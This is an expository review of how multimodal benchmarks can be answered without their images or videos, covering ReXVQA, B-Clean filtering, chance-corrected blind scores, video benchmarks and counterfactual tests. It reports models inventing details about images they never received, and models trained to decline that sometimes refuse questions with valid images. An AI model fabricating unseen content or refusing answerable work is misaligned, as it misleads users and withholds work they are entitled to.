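Other researchers keep every question and change how much each one counts. *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* finds that VSI-Bench scores depend strongly on the value of the correct answer and on the type of object, and reweights the questions to cancel these effects. This changes the ranking of models considerably. Reweighting avoids losing 54% of the questions, but it corrects only for factors that researchers have measured.

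## Medical benchmarks answered without the scans

Unlike VSI-Bench and most other current benchmarks, ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, has a training set. With its roughly 573,000 questions, researchers can run the test that Jabri and colleagues ran on Visual7W. Stanford University researchers did so in a March 2026 study of how well models answer image questions without the images. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 ReXVQA questions with their options and answers but no X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored the radiologists and all the multimodal models in the comparison.

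The model probably didn't memorize the test, because its developers released it about nine months before ReXVQA came out and one of the two test sets is private. Its result shows that the test doesn't require sight. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, cites the result as a sign that "something is deeply wrong" with how current models see, but a result from a model with no image encoder doesn't measure how well other models see. The Stanford researchers say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images.

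### What the text of ReXVQA gives away

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn radiologists' written reports into bullet points and then into four-option questions (chance level 25%). GPT-4o worked from the reports alone, and radiologists reviewed samples of its output. The correct option therefore restates what a radiologist wrote about a real patient, while GPT-4o had to invent plausible wrong options. A text-only model could learn to tell the two apart, as one did on Perez and colleagues' surgical questions.

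The type of question may also help models answer without the X-rays. About 36.5% of the questions test whether a model can tell which findings are absent. Radiologists' reports routinely rule out the same few dangerous conditions, such as a collapsed lung, so a model could learn that these are usually the right answer when a question asks what is absent. Scores with the X-rays fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, scored 83.3% on questions about absent findings and 51.1% on questions about present ones. MedGemma, which has medical training, scored about 85% on both. Qwen2.5-VL's gap may also exist because it is easier to see that a lung is normal than to name what is wrong with it.

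Another 20.9% of the questions ask for a likely diagnosis, and these can give away the answer by naming a body part. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI scans, reports that when the medical model Lingshu-7B answers such questions without the scan, it often gives pneumonia for a lung and osteoarthritis for a knee, because those diagnoses are common there.

Models can answer many ReXVQA questions without the X-rays, even if they were not trained on the benchmark. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave five large vision-language models 500 of its questions with and without the X-rays. On the questions where a model gave a usable answer both times, average accuracy was 74% with the X-rays and 61% without them. The models kept 73% of their above-chance accuracy when they had only general knowledge and any hints in the wording to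 go on.

The Stanford researchers attribute their text-only model's success to hidden cues in the benchmark's text and structure, but they don't identify the cues. Testing a model on the answer options alone would show whether their wording is enough to answer correctly, and scoring each type of question separately would show how much the questions about absent findings contribute to the model's success.

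The human scores are also a weaker standard than the label "radiologists" implies. They come from three radiology residents who answered 200 sampled questions and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Like Chao and colleagues' workers on Visual7W, the residents had not studied the benchmark's training questions, while the text-only model was trained on 100,000 of them.

Radiologists did better than the AI systems on a test that offers fewer clues. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists answer yes-or-no questions about a balanced set of 200 chest X-rays. The two who read the original images scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

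### Four frontier models on six benchmarks

The Stanford researchers also tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six existing benchmarks, without training them on the questions. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MedXpertQA-MM (clinical cases with images) and MicroVQA (microscopy). The others are MMMU-Pro and two video benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU. When the researchers removed the images or video frames and changed nothing else in the prompt, the models kept roughly 70 to 80% of their accuracy.

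That figure is the score without the scans divided by the score with them, not corrected for chance. On VQA-RAD, where the researchers used 430 yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with the scans and 50% by guessing without them would keep 71% of its accuracy.

A model can also score well on yes-or-no questions by favoring the more common answer. Lotfinia and colleagues gave MedGemma-27B-text, a medical model that accepts only text, 452 questions about findings that were all present, so the correct answer was always "yes". It scored 91.8% because it says "yes" to nearly every question of this kind. On the full set of 2,548 questions, it scored 55.3%, higher than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), both of which had the X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on cases with the finding and on cases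 without it. MedGemma-27B-text's balanced accuracy on questions about findings was 49.4%, about what random guessing would give.

For three of the benchmarks, the Stanford researchers report how many questions each of three models answered correctly without the images, so the results can be corrected for chance. These results use GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5. The last column gives the share of each model's above-chance accuracy that remained without the images.

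| Benchmark | Chance level | Model | Without images | With images | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 57% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 57% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 52% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 64% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 31% |
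| MMMU-Pro | 12.8% | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 56% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 67% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 47% |

The shares average about 51%. This is far too high for a test of vision, but lower than a reader would expect from the 70 to 80% figure. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest with images on all three benchmarks, relied least on the text. Its results conflict with the researchers' statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. It scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. The statement may be based on a separate set of runs.

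The chance level for MMMU-Pro is uncertain. The Stanford researchers describe its questions as having four options, but Yue and colleagues increased the number to as many as ten, which gives the 12.8% in the table. If the Stanford researchers used a four-option version, the three shares fall to 45%, 57% and 35%.

### Images that are missing without notice

The researchers call it a mirage when a model that received no image answers as if it had. To measure how often this happens, they wrote 200 questions with no images and sent them without comment. Asked for the license plate number shown, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that it was from Texas. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a standard-format report with no abnormal findings. Nearly every model gave such answers more often when the prompt included a common instruction to base its statements on the visual evidence.

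They then ran two versions of a blind test on GPT-5.1. In the silent version, they removed the images and kept the usual instructions. In the other, they told the model that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for its best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower when the model was told on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, the silent version scored higher in 23 of the 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. If neither version had an advantage, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tries.

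The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that assumes an image is present also uses patterns that people can't easily spot. A simpler explanation is possible. The second prompt also asks for a reason and tells the model to rely on its knowledge, and either instruction could discourage it from choosing an option just because it looks like a typical correct answer. Familiarity with the test may also contribute, since naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

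Whatever the cause, a blind filter that tells the model the image is missing can let through questions that the same model would answer correctly if it weren't told. *Video-Index* tells its models that they won't see the video, so its blind scores could be too low.

Running the test silently is not always enough, because the blind score also depends on how testers withhold the image. With no X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of Lotfinia and colleagues' questions about findings, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the multimodal systems that normally use the image answered "no" whenever they answered such a question. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tests models on blank, noisy and unrelated images, with a short prompt that asks for an answer without explanation.

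Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions with a blank or wrong image. It answered 44.7% of them as if the image were valid, and 89.9% when instructed to answer directly. The researchers also trained ten models to decline such questions, which lowered the rate from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The trained models sometimes declined questions with valid images too, up to 25% of the time in one of the four training runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

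A model that declines to answer without the image would score close to zero on a blind test, even if the benchmark were full of clues to the answers. To find such flaws, testers therefore need to make the model choose an option, for example by comparing the probabilities it assigns to each one, as Brown and colleagues did.

Lotfinia and colleagues avoid the problem by always supplying a valid X-ray. They swap in another patient's X-ray that shows the opposite of the correct answer and check whether the system changes its response. The four systems that used the image changed between 48.4% and 59.5% of their correct answers and kept the rest, even though the new X-ray contradicted them.

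### Removing every question that a model answers blind

To make existing benchmarks usable, the Stanford researchers propose a procedure called B-Clean:

1. Give every model in the comparison the full benchmark without the images, and don't mention that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. As an optional step, train a text-only model on the removed questions and on the benchmark's training set, if it has one, and remove the questions that this model can answer too.
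4. Score the same models, with the images, on the questions that remain.

They skipped the optional step and compared three models. B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The table shows each model's accuracy with the images, before and after B-Clean.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
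| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

The researchers take the lower scores and changed rankings as a sign that non-visual answers had inflated the original results. But both ranking changes involve GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores after cleaning differ by only 1.1 points on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 on MedXpertQA-MM. With so few questions left, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points if the two models' errors are independent.

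### How much of B-Clean's effect is luck

B-Clean removes a question if any model answers it correctly. On a five-option question, at least one of three random guessers will be right 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. Even if every question in MicroVQA required the image, B-Clean would remove about 508 of the 1,042 with three guessers. The share removed rises with each additional model, reaching 89% with ten guessers.

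The counts also suggest that the three models did not find the same flawed questions in MicroVQA. If each model's correct blind answers were independent of the others', 219 questions would have survived, and 240 did. The overlap would have been much greater if the flawed questions gave away their answers to any capable reader. On MMMU-Pro, 428 questions survived, compared with 251 expected under independence, so the models' correct blind answers overlapped more.

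GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, nearly two standard errors below the 20% expected by chance. The selection would tend to produce a score below chance, because B-Clean removed every question GPT-5.1 answered correctly without the image. Its blind answers to the remaining questions are all wrong, so it would score zero if it ignored every image and repeated them.

With the images, GPT-5.1 answered about 75% of the removed MicroVQA questions correctly, but 15% of those that remained. The gap could mean, as the researchers suggest, that its original score came mostly from questions it could answer without the images. It could also mean that easy questions are easy with or without an image, so that mostly hard or faulty ones remain. If 3% of MicroVQA's answer keys were wrong and none of those questions were removed, they would make up 13% of the cleaned set.

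MMMU-Pro's results are less ambiguous. B-Clean removed a similar share of the benchmark's questions, but the models' scores fell by less than 9 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not fall at all. The remaining questions were evidently only a little harder for the models than the removed ones, so answering without the images can't account for much of the models' original scores.

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to 4,751 questions from ten datasets, flagging a question if at least one of five models answered it correctly without the image. The rule flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions. With five independent random guessers instead, it would have flagged 69.9%. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the count is not very informative for multiple-choice questions. The rule flagged 86.2% of yes-or-no questions, against 96.9% expected from guessing. It flagged only 17.5% of the other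 open-ended questions, which can almost never be answered correctly by luck.

Two problems probably made the 61.0% too low. GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions when the images were withheld and to 38% when they were included, so the rule often had answers from only four models. On MMMU-Pro, the models scored an average of 6% without the images and 10% with them, far below chance for four options, which suggests a scoring fault. Leaving out MMMU-Pro raises the flagged share of multiple-choice questions to about 70%, compared with roughly 68% expected from guessing.

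On MicroVQA, the models averaged 57% accuracy without the images, nearly three times the chance level, and only 60% with them. The benchmark is therefore easy to answer blind, but counting the questions that at least one model got right doesn't show this. That rule flagged 74% of the questions, close to the 71% expected from luck.

Repeating each question would make the filter less dependent on luck. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did this with 11,990 text-only, four-option questions from Ukraine's exams for judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and removed each question the model answered correctly at least five times. Random guessing would reach that threshold on 2.7% of questions. The model was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, while random guessing would be expected to do this on fewer than one.

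Ovcharov also used different models for filtering and for reporting results, unlike B-Clean, which revealed a problem that repetition can't fix. Given only the answer options for the 8,128 remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% chance level, just as GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the cleaned MicroVQA. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same test. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that scores on a cleaned benchmark are only relative and don't apply to models that took no part in the cleaning.

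### Answers from text and answers from imagined images

B-Clean treats all correct answers given without the image alike. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that these answers come from two different processes. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text and ignores the missing image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a false image and answers as if it had seen that image.

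The researchers tested whether mirage-like answers could be detected from the internal activity of two vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They had each model answer questions with and without the image. They labeled an answer given with the image mirage-like if it matched the model's answer without the image and used similar wording. They labeled it not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said that it could not see one. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the model's internal activity when it had the image. To keep the probes from relying on a question's topic, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each question four ways and paired versions of the same question that received different labels.

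The table shows the accuracy of the simplest probe on the models' main internal activity and of a classifier that used only the words of the response. Guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | Ovis, probe | Ovis, words only | Qwen, probe | Qwen, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

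The probes beat the word classifier every time, though sometimes by very little. Another type of probe reached 97.4% on VQA-RAD using the difference between the model's activity with and without the image. This probe may simply have detected refusals, because its label depends on whether the model declined to answer without the image, and its input included activity from that same response.

Ben-Levi and colleagues think the probes work best on VQA-RAD because nearly all of its mirages come from imagined images, while only some of the mirages in the other benchmarks do. GPT-5 mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers as requiring the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how the probability that Ovis assigns to the correct answer changes when the question's text replaces a bare "What is the answer?"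 If the logarithms they report are natural, the text multiplies that probability by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and 1.3 on MedXpertQA, but lowers it to about 0.7 times its original value on VQA-RAD.

The evidence for two processes is indirect. VQA-RAD also differs from the other two benchmarks in subject and format, and either difference could make its mirages easier to detect. Ben-Levi and colleagues also trained probes on only those questions from the other two benchmarks that seemed to need the image. These probes were about 58% accurate, no better than probes trained on the questions that didn't seem to need it. The probes were substantially less accurate with labels based on B-Clean's criterion, which counts a question as safe if the model can't answer it correctly without the image.

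They conclude that cleaning a benchmark's text can reduce answers from text patterns but is unlikely to stop models from imagining images. That matters more for a hospital, where a model might describe a scan that failed to upload, than for a benchmark score. In Ahmed and colleagues' theory, a mirage is the model's most likely answer about the image, given the question. An imagined image therefore cannot contain any information about the real one beyond what the question, the options and general knowledge provide. If it leads a model to the correct option more often than chance, the text made the answer predictable.

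## What a score without the picture proves, tested on six video benchmarks

Piercy and colleagues ran the same kind of test on six video benchmarks and corrected their results for chance, which the Stanford researchers had not done for their figure of 70 to 80%. Piercy's team also tested whether answer options help a model find evidence in a video or only help it choose at the end. They work for OnDeck AI, and one of the systems they tested, Gaia, is apparently the company's own agent, whose design they withhold.

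### Six benchmarks with and without the video

The table shows Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy in percent. Without the video, it still received the question and the options.

| Benchmark | Questions | Options | Chance level | Without video | With video | Raw ratio | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 5 | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 46.5 | 30.4 |
| EgoSchema | 500 | 5 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.5 |
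| LVBench | 1,549 | 4 | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 48.0 | 26.1 |
| QBench-Video | 868 | 2 to 4 | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 66.1 | 32.4 |
| Perception Test | 454 | 3 or 5 | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 45.8 | 12.2 |
| Video-MME v2 | 3,200 | about 8 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 39.1 | 25.1 |

On EgoSchema, which uses first-person video, the model kept (47.6 − 20)/(80.6 − 20) = 45.5% of its above-chance accuracy. On Perception Test it kept (37.8 − 31.6)/(82.6 − 31.6) = 12.2%. The raw ratios of the two scores are nearly the same for NExT-QA and Perception Test, although the model kept more than twice as much of its above-chance accuracy on NExT-QA. The chance-corrected shares average 29%, compared with 51% for the raw ratios. Gaia's chance-corrected average is 26%.

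When the video was replaced with a black, silent one, this model scored within 4.1 points of its results with no video, so the way of withholding the video made little difference to its scores.

Some of the questions are easy to answer blind. One EgoSchema item asks which two materials someone used to stir paint in a coconut shell, and only one of the five options names two materials. An LVBench item asks which floor the Shibuya Sky observation deck in Tokyo is on, a fact found in guidebooks. The wording of the options may also help. In the two EgoSchema items that Piercy and colleagues print as examples of blind success, six of the eight wrong options contain an adverb such as "Carefully" or "Enthusiastically", and neither correct option does. Two hand-picked items are weak evidence, but an answer-only test on all 500 would show whether the pattern is general.

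Piercy and colleagues came closest to such a test with five rules that need no model. The rules pick the longest option, the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the question, the one most like the other options or the one least like them. The best rule for each benchmark scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance, with the largest gain on EgoSchema. These figures are slightly too high because the best rule was chosen after seeing the results. Gemini without the video beat the best rule by 10.8 points on average, so most of its success without the video came from something less mechanical, probably general knowledge.

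Piercy and colleagues also report that removing the question lowers accuracy to about chance. This does not rule out an image-only shortcut, because their "no question" condition, in which Gemini scored 20.5% on NExT-QA, also removed the options. When Zhang, Li and Fernando hid the question but kept the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 62.3% on the same benchmark.

### Showing the options only at the end

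An agent here is a model that searches a video step by step before it answers, for example by looking up clips and inspecting single frames. If it can see the options from the start, it can look for evidence for each one. A higher score on multiple-choice questions than on open ones may therefore mean that the options improved its search, or that choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer.

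Option-delayed replay separates these explanations:

1. The agent receives the question without the options, searches the video and finishes its answer. A program records every step.
2. The researchers restore the record up to a chosen point and add the options to the question.
3. If that point is halfway through, the agent continues its search with the options in view. If it is the end, the agent can only pick an option.

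Piercy and colleagues ran this on three agents and six benchmarks. In all 18 combinations, showing the options only at the end changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points compared with showing them from the start. The table gives Gaia's scores in percent. For the "matched" column, a separate language model chose the option closest to the agent's written answer. For the last column, a language model graded the written answer against the text of the target.

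| Benchmark | Options from the start | Options at the end | Written answer, matched | Written answer, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 55.5 |
| EgoSchema | 81.0 | 80.8 | 72.8 | 18.2 |
| LVBench | 82.3 | 79.2 | 67.8 | 58.7 |
| QBench-Video | 68.3 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 51.6 |
| Perception Test | 80.6 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 64.1 |
| Video-MME v2 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 |

The options helped these agents mainly when they chose an answer, and did little to improve their search. Showing the options halfway through changed how the agents searched. For instance, the share of next steps that looked up clips rose from 4.0% to 10.1%. But accuracy did not improve consistently. For an agent called DVD, it rose by 2.5 points on Video-MME v2 and fell by 3.0 points on QBench-Video.

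The size of the gap between multiple-choice and written answers is much less certain. The judge rates each written answer from 0 to 100, and Piercy and colleagues count 80 or more as correct. The average gap across all systems is 13.0 points with a cutoff of 50 and 42.2 with a cutoff of 90. EgoSchema's targets are summaries of whole clips, so a correct summary can easily differ from the official one, which may explain much of the 18.2%. Piercy and colleagues report that showing the options at the end recovered 79 to 100% of Gaia's gap, but the lower figure falls to 33% with a cutoff of 50. The 3.4-point result is more reliable because it compares two multiple-choice scores, which need no judge.

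Replay also leaves weak decoys in place. At the end, the agent sees the question and all the options, so it can still rule out implausible ones without using the video. Gaia scored 44.4% on EgoSchema with no video.

### Corrected answers in LVBench

To find out how many faults LVBench contains, Piercy and colleagues paid an outside company to have 34 annotators answer all 1,549 questions again. Each annotator wrote an answer and marked the part of the video that supported it before seeing the official answer. They judged 19 questions unanswerable and changed the official answer to 313 of the other 1,530 (20.5%).

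Most of these changes were rewordings. Only 94 of them, 6.1% of the questions, moved the correct answer to a different existing option. This is probably why Gemini's accuracy with the video rose only from 84.1% to 84.9% on the corrected questions, though Gaia's rose from 82.2% to 86.3%. The original questions marked some right answers wrong. In one question, two options read "RACE TO RESCUE", and only one counted as correct.

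The corrections didn't remove the shortcuts. Gemini's score without the video rose from 40.7% to 41.8%, and its chance-corrected share from 26.5% to 28.0%, so faulty answers don't explain why it did so well.

### Shortcuts that exist and shortcuts that models use

EgoSchema's blind score shows that a model can answer many of the benchmark's questions without the video, but not that Gemini ignored the video when it had one. The two scores imply that Gemini answered at least 28% of the questions correctly both with and without the video (47.6 + 80.6 − 100). On those questions, a model would give the same answers whether it watched the video or relied on the text.

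A model sometimes gives different answers with and without the video. One NExT-QA question asks how a girl picks up food after cooking it. Without the video, Gemini correctly chose "use tongs". With the video, it wrongly chose "with her hands", so it had not just repeated its blind answer. B-Clean deletes every question that a model answers correctly without the video, whether or not the model uses the same shortcut when it has the video.

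Researchers in natural language inference had the same argument earlier. After models that saw only the hypothesis did well on datasets such as SNLI, many researchers inferred that models trained on such data don't really use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. The language model RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, labeled 70% of the test items correctly from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences.

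They then took items that a model could label from the hypothesis alone or by matching words, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a lush green field, which made the hypothesis false, and the new one put her in the Sahara, which made it true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa was right on 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items and on about 75% of 300 more from a related task.

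The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper is a little too strong. The study tested only RoBERTa, which was right just 42% of the time on items whose label changed from "undecided" to "true". But they are right to conclude that a high score on part of the input is a warning that models might be ignoring the rest, not proof that they are.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and extended it to images. They replace one part of the input with the same part of another, randomly chosen item, such as a different photograph under the same question, and count how often the model changes its answer. Their ten datasets included VQA 2.0 and NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about two images is true. When they checked 50 swapped items from each by hand, the model's original answer was no longer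 right for 92% of VQA 2.0 items and 96% of NLVR2 items.

Elazar and colleagues found that reliance on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. With more worked examples, GPT-3 became more accurate but responded less to swaps. They also argue against deleting part of the input for a model that normally gets all of it, because the model may behave strangely on input unlike its training data. That objection applies to most current blind tests, which prompt an already trained model without the image or video.

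In a multiple-choice test, a random replacement image might not support any of the options, so testers need one that supports a particular decoy. In the railway example, that would be a photograph in which the umbrella leans against the bench and the bicycle stands near the tracks. Lotfinia and colleagues did much the same when they swapped in X-rays that showed the opposite finding. *Auditing Failure Attribution* studies AI judges that look for the error in a record of an agent's work. It moves a single misleading cue and leaves the rest of the record, including the error, unchanged, so any change in the judge's answer must come from that cue.

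### Guessing the missing question

Some researchers also doubt that answering correctly from part of the input is always a flaw. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options from text questions. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

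Balepur and colleagues then read the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess had the same meaning as the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer, and the researchers treat it as soft evidence even though it passed three checks.

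Reading a model's reasoning can also help repair a question. One question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not from a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice benchmarks, includes a similar test. A model answers from the options alone and guesses the missing question, and a second prompt is used to check whether the guess matches the original.

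This defense works for tests that hide the question, because a model that infers a missing science question and answers it is using the knowledge that the test is meant to measure. It doesn't work for the blind score in a test of vision, because a model can infer what a missing picture probably shows without seeing anything.

### Why a low blind score doesn't clear a benchmark

Feng and colleagues made the opposite point in 2019, that a model's failure when given only part of the input doesn't show that the data is free of shortcuts. They showed this by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis of each SNLI item. For example, the codes A and B together meant "true", while A and F, or C and B, meant "false". Neither code reveals the label on its own, so a model that sees only one sentence gains nothing from the codes, but a model that sees both can look up the answer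 without understanding the text.

They also found a weaker version of this in the real data. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, cutting errors by 15%. One of the words that helped was "camera". In the training data, people near a camera tended to be smiling, so the model learned that a hypothesis about a crying boy was probably false, which a person couldn't infer from the word "camera" alone.

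Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, rely on the inference that Feng and colleagues warned against. They collected 540 images and their original questions from 21 benchmarks, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image. Six open models answered 40 to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9% without it. Singla and colleagues conclude that the questions can't be answered from their text.

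But these questions have no answer options, and a language model grades the answers, so the chance level is close to zero. The same models kept 10% to 15% of their accuracy without the image, about the same share as Gemini kept on Perception Test, where its blind score was 37.8%. The result also doesn't show whether the original benchmarks' decoys were good. The largest of the six models has about 11 billion parameters, and Singla and colleagues left the commercial models out of this test to save money. Models with more general knowledge might answer more of the questions blind.

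A low blind score also doesn't show that the answer key is correct. The hardest of the four new sets contained questions that Gemini wrote from the image alone, and the six models scored only 2 to 4% on it without the image. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers for that set. Those items would have passed a blind test even without the corrections.

### Using blind answers to check a result

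A blind test can also check a specific finding about a model without deleting anything from the benchmark. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes of 20 models with those of people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks. Each question kept only the correct option and one random decoy, so chance was 50%. The models scored 57% to 94% with the image and 49% to 60% without it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate, fell from 93.5% to 55.2%, so it kept 12% of its above-chance accuracy.

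Each participant saw some images for 80 milliseconds and looked at others for as long as they liked. Models that encode the image and the text separately, such as CLIP, mostly made mistakes like those people made after a glimpse. The stronger models built on a language model made mistakes more like those people made when they took their time. To make sure this difference didn't come from guessing based on the text, Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the questions each model had missed without the image, between 317 and 498 per model.

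They measured the difference with an index that is positive when a model's mistakes look more like the mistakes people made when they read the question first and took their time, and negative when they look more like the mistakes people made after a glimpse. Restricting the questions lowered the average from 0.054 to 0.037 for models built on a language model and raised it from −0.068 to −0.057 for the others, so the two types of model still differed. But the index for Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 0.189 to 0.055, so the result is less secure for individual models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the 20 models, the researchers used blind answers from a newer model because they no longer had access to the original.

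With two options, a model that learns nothing from the text is still right half the time. The restricted set therefore leaves out about half of the sound questions by chance, along with any that have a shortcut. Each question kept only one decoy, so the blind scores are weak evidence about the original benchmarks, where a model could also compare decoys with each other.

### Damaged images and missing images

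*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) shows that a benchmark can pass a blind test and still let models answer without looking at the right thing. The study tested seven open models on three benchmarks, damaging the images by increasing amounts. POPE and MME use yes-or-no questions, which in POPE ask whether a particular object is in the picture. A-OKVQA questions have four options. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models, in percent.

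| Benchmark | Chance level | Whole image | Three quarters blacked out | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 50 | 94 to 98 | 76 to 81 | 50 to 57 |
| MME | 50 | 79 to 92 | 66 to 81 | 50 to 56 |
| A-OKVQA | 25 | 77 to 90 | 64 to 72 | 38 to 51 |

Scores without an image were near chance only on POPE and MME, although Lan and colleagues describe all of them that way. On A-OKVQA, the best model kept 40% of its above-chance accuracy without the image.

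When three quarters of the image is blacked out, the remaining quarter may still show part of the object, so high accuracy does not prove that the models took a shortcut. Lan and colleagues therefore blacked out the object itself in the images for POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes". When they blacked out exactly the object's pixels, the models still answered "yes" in 67 to 94% of cases, though some of these answers may be reasonable because the black shape keeps the object's outline. When they blacked out a whole rectangle around the object, the models answered "yes" in 44 to 84% of cases.

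Replacing the object with an unrelated one is the clearest test because it changes the correct answer to "no". Six models still answered "yes" between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the time. Some edited pictures may have shown a second copy of the object, which would make these figures too high. But a general bias toward "yes" is unlikely to explain them, since the models showed little preference for either answer without an image.

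The rest of the scene is a likelier cause. In one example, a model still reported a baseball glove after the researchers had removed it from the photograph. A model can get such a question right by knowing that gloves go with baseball. It needs both the question and the picture to do this, just as a model needs both of Feng and colleagues' code words, so neither a blind test nor an image-only test can detect the shortcut. Dancette and colleagues' rule that "what" and "sport" plus a visible racket predict "tennis" works the same way.

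Models also react differently to a missing image than to one that is hard to read. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an answer option to the yes-or-no questions. Without any image, six of the seven models almost never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. When random noise made up three quarters of the image, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%, while the other five chose it at most 16% of the time. A model that guesses when the image is missing may therefore decline to answer when the image is unreadable, so a tester who tries only one condition can easily misjudge how the model handles the other.
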